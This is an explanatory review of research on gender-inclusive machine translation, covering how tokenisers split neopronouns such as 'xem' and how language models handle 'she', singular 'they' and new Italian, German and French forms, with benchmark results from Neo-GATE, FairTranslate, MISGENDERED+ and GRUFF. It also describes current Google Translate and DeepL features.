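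Translating "xe" with gender-neutral phrasing can lose some of what the pronoun expresses. Piergentili helped propose gender-neutral translation in 2023, but Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) described its limits in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*. Neutral phrasing can be long-winded, and they consider it arguably impossible for some Italian words, such as those for family members. They also cite the view that it "conceals gender", whereas people choose neopronouns and new word endings partly to state openly who they are.

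In one of their Italian examples, a speaker who likes being surrounded by friends would ordinarily say "circondato dai miei amici", with masculine forms for both the speaker and the friends. The neutral version, "Mi piace avere persone amiche intorno a me" (roughly "I like to have people who are friends around me"), sounds more formal, but readers wouldn't notice that it avoids specifying gender. The third version uses neomorphemes, which are new word endings. Here the ending is an asterisk, as in "circondat\*" and "amic\*", which readers will notice.

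Neutral translation prevents misgendering partly by leaving out what a neopronoun conveys about a person, which is a form of erasure. It is still much better than the German "er" ("he") for someone who isn't a man, and a person who isn't out to everyone may even prefer it.

Visible forms can cause the opposite problem. An engine that used the asterisk for everyone whose gender the English leaves open would attach a conspicuous and disputed form to many people who never asked for it. Piergentili and colleagues accept that no approach fits every case. It is probably most sensible to use neutral wording when the source doesn't indicate a person's pronouns, and a visible pronoun when the source contains one. To do this, an engine must distinguish singular "they" for an unknown person from "they" as someone's chosen pronoun, and a single sentence often doesn't show which is meant.

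## Why systems fail on rare pronouns and what has been tried

Lauscher and colleagues measured how often the three engines failed but did not establish why. Finding a cause usually requires access to a model's internals, so later researchers have mostly studied openly available language models, often using only English text.

### How a tokeniser splits "xem"

A language model works with tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that reflects how the token is used. Many models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, get their tokens from byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE builds a vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. Frequent words such as "her" end up as one token, while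 many rare words stay in pieces.

With "xem", it works like this:

1. The tokeniser starts with the letters "x", "e" and "m".
2. It merges "e" and "m", because "em" is common in English words such as "system" and "problem".
3. It has no rule for merging "x" with "em", a sequence that was too rare in the text it learned from, so "xem" stays as two tokens.

*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) compared the tokens for gendered pronouns and neopronouns. It used the variant "xir" where Lauscher and colleagues used "xyr".

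| Form | "She" | "Xe" |
|---|---|---|
| Nominative | she | xe |
| Accusative | her | x + em |
| Dependent possessive | her | x + ir |
| Independent possessive | hers | x + irs |
| Reflexive | her + self | x + ir + self |

"Xe" and "xem" have no token in common, so a model has to learn from very few examples that they belong to the same set. The piece "em" is also the accusative of "ey" and occurs inside unrelated words, so its embedding reflects many uses that have nothing to do with "xe". Splitting can't be the whole explanation, though, because "xe" and "ey" are single tokens in this vocabulary and still appear too rarely in training data for a model to learn much about them.

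Ovalle and colleagues tested four small English models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each test item stated a person's pronouns and then left a gap for one of them in the next sentence. The smallest model chose the right pronoun set 97% of the time for "he", 72% for "she" and less than 1% for "xe". In 85% of the "xe" items, it also rated the correct sentence as less likely than an ungrammatical one with a word such as "the" or "these" before the pronoun. The model seems to have treated the pronoun as a noun, much like the engine that produced "Eir-Ring".

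### Giving each form its own token

To fix this, Ovalle and colleagues added every form of "xe" to the vocabulary as a whole token. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced some gendered pronouns with "xe". In one version, they adjusted only the embeddings. The results below are for the smallest model, with 10% of the pronouns replaced.

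| Tokens | What they trained | "Xe" correct | "He" correct | "The xe" errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing | 0.7% | 96.8% | 85.0% |
| Ordinary | whole model | 14.5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |
| Whole | whole model | 37.8% | 94.8% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary | embeddings only | 16.8% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Whole | embeddings only | 53.6% | 85.0% | 34.8% |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 14.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 58.4% with whole tokens. The smallest model reached 58.4% when half the pronouns in its training texts were neopronouns. The table is better evidence about the cause, because the fine-tuned models all learned from the same proportion of neopronouns. More exposure to "xe" helped a little, and whole tokens helped much more.

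This is an early result on small English models, and it involved no translation. Even the best model in the table chose the wrong form of "xe" in 60% of cases, such as "xem" where the sentence needed "xir", and its accuracy on "he" fell by 12 points. The researchers also tested only one neopronoun set. Each additional set would need its own tokens and more training, so the method doesn't meet the requirement that software accept new pronouns at any time.

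### When the model overlooks a familiar pronoun

Splitting doesn't explain why engines also make mistakes with "she", which is a single token. Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, including Nozza and Lauscher, looked for another cause in *A Tale of Pronouns* (2023). They translated the WinoMT sentences into Spanish and German with the largest versions of two openly available models, Flan-T5 and mT0.

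Women in stereotypically male jobs were the hardest cases. In Spanish, Flan-T5 got 39% of them right and mT0 got 12%, compared with 80% and 86% for men in stereotypically female jobs. For example, when a mechanic fixed a problem for an editor "and she charged a thousand dollars", Flan-T5 wrote "el mecánico" instead of "la mecánica".

The researchers then used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input word contributed to each output word. When the models wrongly used a masculine word for a woman's job, the English pronoun had contributed about 14% less to that word than it did when they correctly used a feminine one. The researchers found no such pattern for men.

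Overlooking the pronoun doesn't fully explain the errors, though. In most of the groups they compared, the pronoun contributed more for women than for men, yet the models still made more mistakes with women. The models may default to masculine forms, so they can ignore "he" and still be right, but have to give "she" enough weight to override the default.

Attanasio and colleagues tried to remedy this by picking four sentences in which the pronoun had contributed very little, translating them by hand and putting them in the prompt as examples. Flan-T5's accuracy in Spanish rose from 65.1% to 72.2%. Four randomly chosen examples raised it to 68.9%, so about half of the gain came from having any examples. In German, accuracy rose less, from 67.5% to 69.8%.

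Most of the study is about "he" and "she", but it includes a preliminary look at 240 sentences with "they". The researchers could identify the Spanish word for the job in 173 of Flan-T5's translations. The word was masculine in 54% of these and feminine in 9%, and its gender was unclear in the rest. The study did not test neopronouns, but if a model gives too little weight to "she", recognising "xe" as a pronoun would probably not be enough for it to translate the rest of the sentence correctly.

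### Asking for new Italian endings

An engine also needs a form to use in the target language. Piergentili and colleagues built Neo-GATE to test whether language models can translate from English into Italian with neomorphemes. Its 841 English sentences give no information about anyone's gender. The Italian reference translations have placeholders where a gendered ending or article would go, and a researcher can fill them with any set of new forms. If the asterisk is used, "The department chair" becomes "L\* direttor\* del dipartimento".

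The references contain 2,479 such words. Coverage is the share of these words that appear in the model's translation in any form, whether masculine, feminine or new. Accuracy is the share of those found words that have the new form. Multiplying the two gives the share of all 2,479 words that the model got right. When GPT-4 was told to use the asterisk but given no examples, its coverage was 57.1% and its accuracy 74.6%, for a combined score of 42.6%.

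Accuracy alone would be misleading, because Mixtral, an openly available model, reached 90% in one setting partly by putting new endings almost everywhere. In a sentence about people remaining silent, it put a schwa on the verb "rimanere" ("remain") and the noun "silenzio" ("silence"), neither of which refers to a person.

| Model | Combined score, asterisk, no examples | Best combined score with examples |
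|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.6% | 58.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.4% | 49.0% |
| Tower 7B | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.3% | 5.4% |

The best prompts contained four or eight examples, each giving an ordinary gendered translation before the one with the new endings. Tower, a model trained specifically for translation, never used these endings when the prompt had no examples. In its public fine-tuning data, Piergentili and colleagues found the singular schwa only three times, in English text, and the asterisk not at all.

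A combined score of 58.8% is too low for unsupervised use, but it shows that a model can learn a form from a few examples, even one that was probably rare in its training data. All four models are now old, and newer ones might do much better. The test also leaves out half of the problem that Lauscher and colleagues studied, because the prompt specifies new endings throughout and the model never has to detect a neopronoun in the English and choose how to handle it.

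### Singular "they" in French

FairTranslate, the English–French dataset by Jourdan and colleagues, does require that kind of decision, but for singular "they" rather than neopronouns. Its 2,418 sentence pairs cover 806 sentences about people at work, each in a male, a female and an inclusive version. The inclusive French uses "iel" and forms such as "un.e".

The researchers tested four openly available models: Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference. These are the averages over the four models:

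| English sentences | Male | Female | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47.2 | 44.2 | 38.4 |
| No sign of gender | 43.3 | 38.5 | 37.3 |
| Pronoun close to the job title | 47.5 | 45.0 | 33.7 |

When the English gives no sign of gender, it is identical in all three versions, and only the French reference differs. The male score is highest there because the models tend to write masculine French. The gap between male and inclusive sentences is 6 points in these cases and grows to 14 when the English contains a pronoun. So "they" or "their", which should have helped, made the translation worse compared with "he" or "his".

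One reason is that the models often treat "they" as plural. In 246 sentences with singular "they", Gemma 2 mostly wrote plural pronouns such as "ils", and still did so in nearly half of them when the prompts were more detailed. BLEU may exaggerate the gap somewhat, since it also penalises good translations whose inclusive forms differ from the reference.

Jourdan and colleagues also counted how many of the 806 inclusive sentences contained any inclusive French. The most detailed prompt described the model as unbiased and LGBTQA+ friendly and listed some inclusive French forms.

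| Model | Basic prompt | Fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 86 |

Even 86 is only 11% of the sentences, but the prompt's wording may have kept the number down. The prompt allowed inclusive forms "only if explicitly requested" and otherwise called for the usual masculine or feminine. None of the sentences contained an explicit request, so a model that followed the instruction literally would never have used an inclusive form. The researchers added the restriction because, without it, the models had made every sentence neutral. That suggests the models could write inclusive French but had trouble judging when to use it.

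The total of 806 is also a demanding standard because it includes 310 sentences, five for each of 62 occupations, that give no sign of gender. Nothing in the English of those sentences calls for "iel", so a system that used inclusive forms only for people described as "they" would reach 496 at most.

### Reusing a pronoun and producing one

Two tests outside translation help show which part of the task is hard. The first, MISGENDERED (2023), uses English sentences. It gives a person's pronouns in full, as in "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and leaves a gap in the next sentence. Models of that period filled the gap correctly 76% of the time for "he" and "she", 31% for "they" and 8% for neopronouns.

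In *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), Tang, Ding and colleagues repeated the test in July 2025 with five newer models, as part of an extended version called MISGENDERED+.

| Model | "He" | "They" | "Xe" | "Xe", with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 97.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 74.8% |
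| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 92.6% |

The two best models had essentially solved this task by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3's low scores are probably weak evidence about neopronouns, because it also got only 21% for "he", a word that must have appeared constantly in its training data. It may have misunderstood what kind of answer the test required, which would explain why examples helped so much.

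Weaker models' accuracy still depended on the pronoun's grammatical form. Across all pronouns, Qwen-Turbo got 91% of subject forms right but only 34% of independent possessives such as "xyrs".

Tang and colleagues also asked the models to infer a person's gender from a name and a pronoun. Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 42% of the time when a sentence combined a woman's name with "he". The expected answers are disputable because pronouns don't reliably show gender, but the result suggests that names like Olivia and Liam could still affect the answers of a model much newer than the 2023 engines.

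*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026), the second test, had seven models fill a gap in German text with "er", "sie" or one of the neopronouns "xier" and "en". Without an earlier sentence for context, the models almost always matched "er" and "sie" to masculine and feminine nouns. They almost never chose a neopronoun, even after a gender-neutral noun such as "Dier Tierarzt\*in" (vet). When an earlier sentence had already used "xier" or "en" for the person, the models could reuse it.

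The models did worse when the text also mentioned someone else with different pronouns, and most of their errors were using that other person's pronoun. People who filled the gaps in 600 of these texts made no mistakes. Across all the texts that introduced the person's pronoun, whether or not they mentioned anyone else, average accuracy was 67% for "xier", about the same as for "er", but only 23% for "en".

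The newest model in the German test was Llama 3.3 70B. The models only had to choose from four options rather than write freely. The test included no reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But Mewes and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gautam in which reasoning models barely beat chance on the English version with several people.

Reusing a pronoun is therefore much easier than producing one unprompted, and translation usually requires producing one. An English text about Liam may contain "xe" many times, but it has no German neopronoun, such as "xier", for the engine to copy. This is a practical argument for the personal settings that Lauscher and colleagues recommended. If the user supplies the German pronoun, the engine only has to reuse it and keep track of who it refers to.

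### Current products

The engines have changed a good deal since 2023. Slator's *Google Updates Translate with AI-Powered Context and Interactive Features* (2026) reports that Google upgraded Translate with its Gemini models in December 2025. In February 2026, Google began adding features that give users more explanation and control, starting with its app in the United States and India.

In 2018 Google began showing both a feminine and a masculine translation for some words and phrases, such as "surgeon" in French. Google's help page *Get gendered translations* describes a choice between those two. Showing both is better than silently choosing "he", but neither is right for someone who uses "xe".

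DeepL gives users more control. According to DeepL's *Ensure consistent tone and style for your brand*, customers can choose ready-made style rules, including some for inclusive language, or describe their own in ordinary words. DeepL's translator applies these custom rules. A customer could presumably write a rule to translate "xe" as "dey", but the rule would apply to everyone called "xe" in the text, including people who use another pronoun in German.

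Recent evaluations have focused on other questions. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) covers openly available models and commercial translation services for Basque, but examines gender bias more generally. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tests only "he" and "she", and acknowledges that this leaves out singular "they" and neopronouns. These studies therefore don't provide a way to update the 2023 scores. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, but the companies behind those models have since released newer ones.

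In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*, Piergentili (2026) concludes that gender-inclusive translation is technically feasible but that current systems do not fully address its difficulties. Based on his work with an Italian e-learning company, he recommends tools that explain their suggestions, leave the user in control and fit into the software writers already use.
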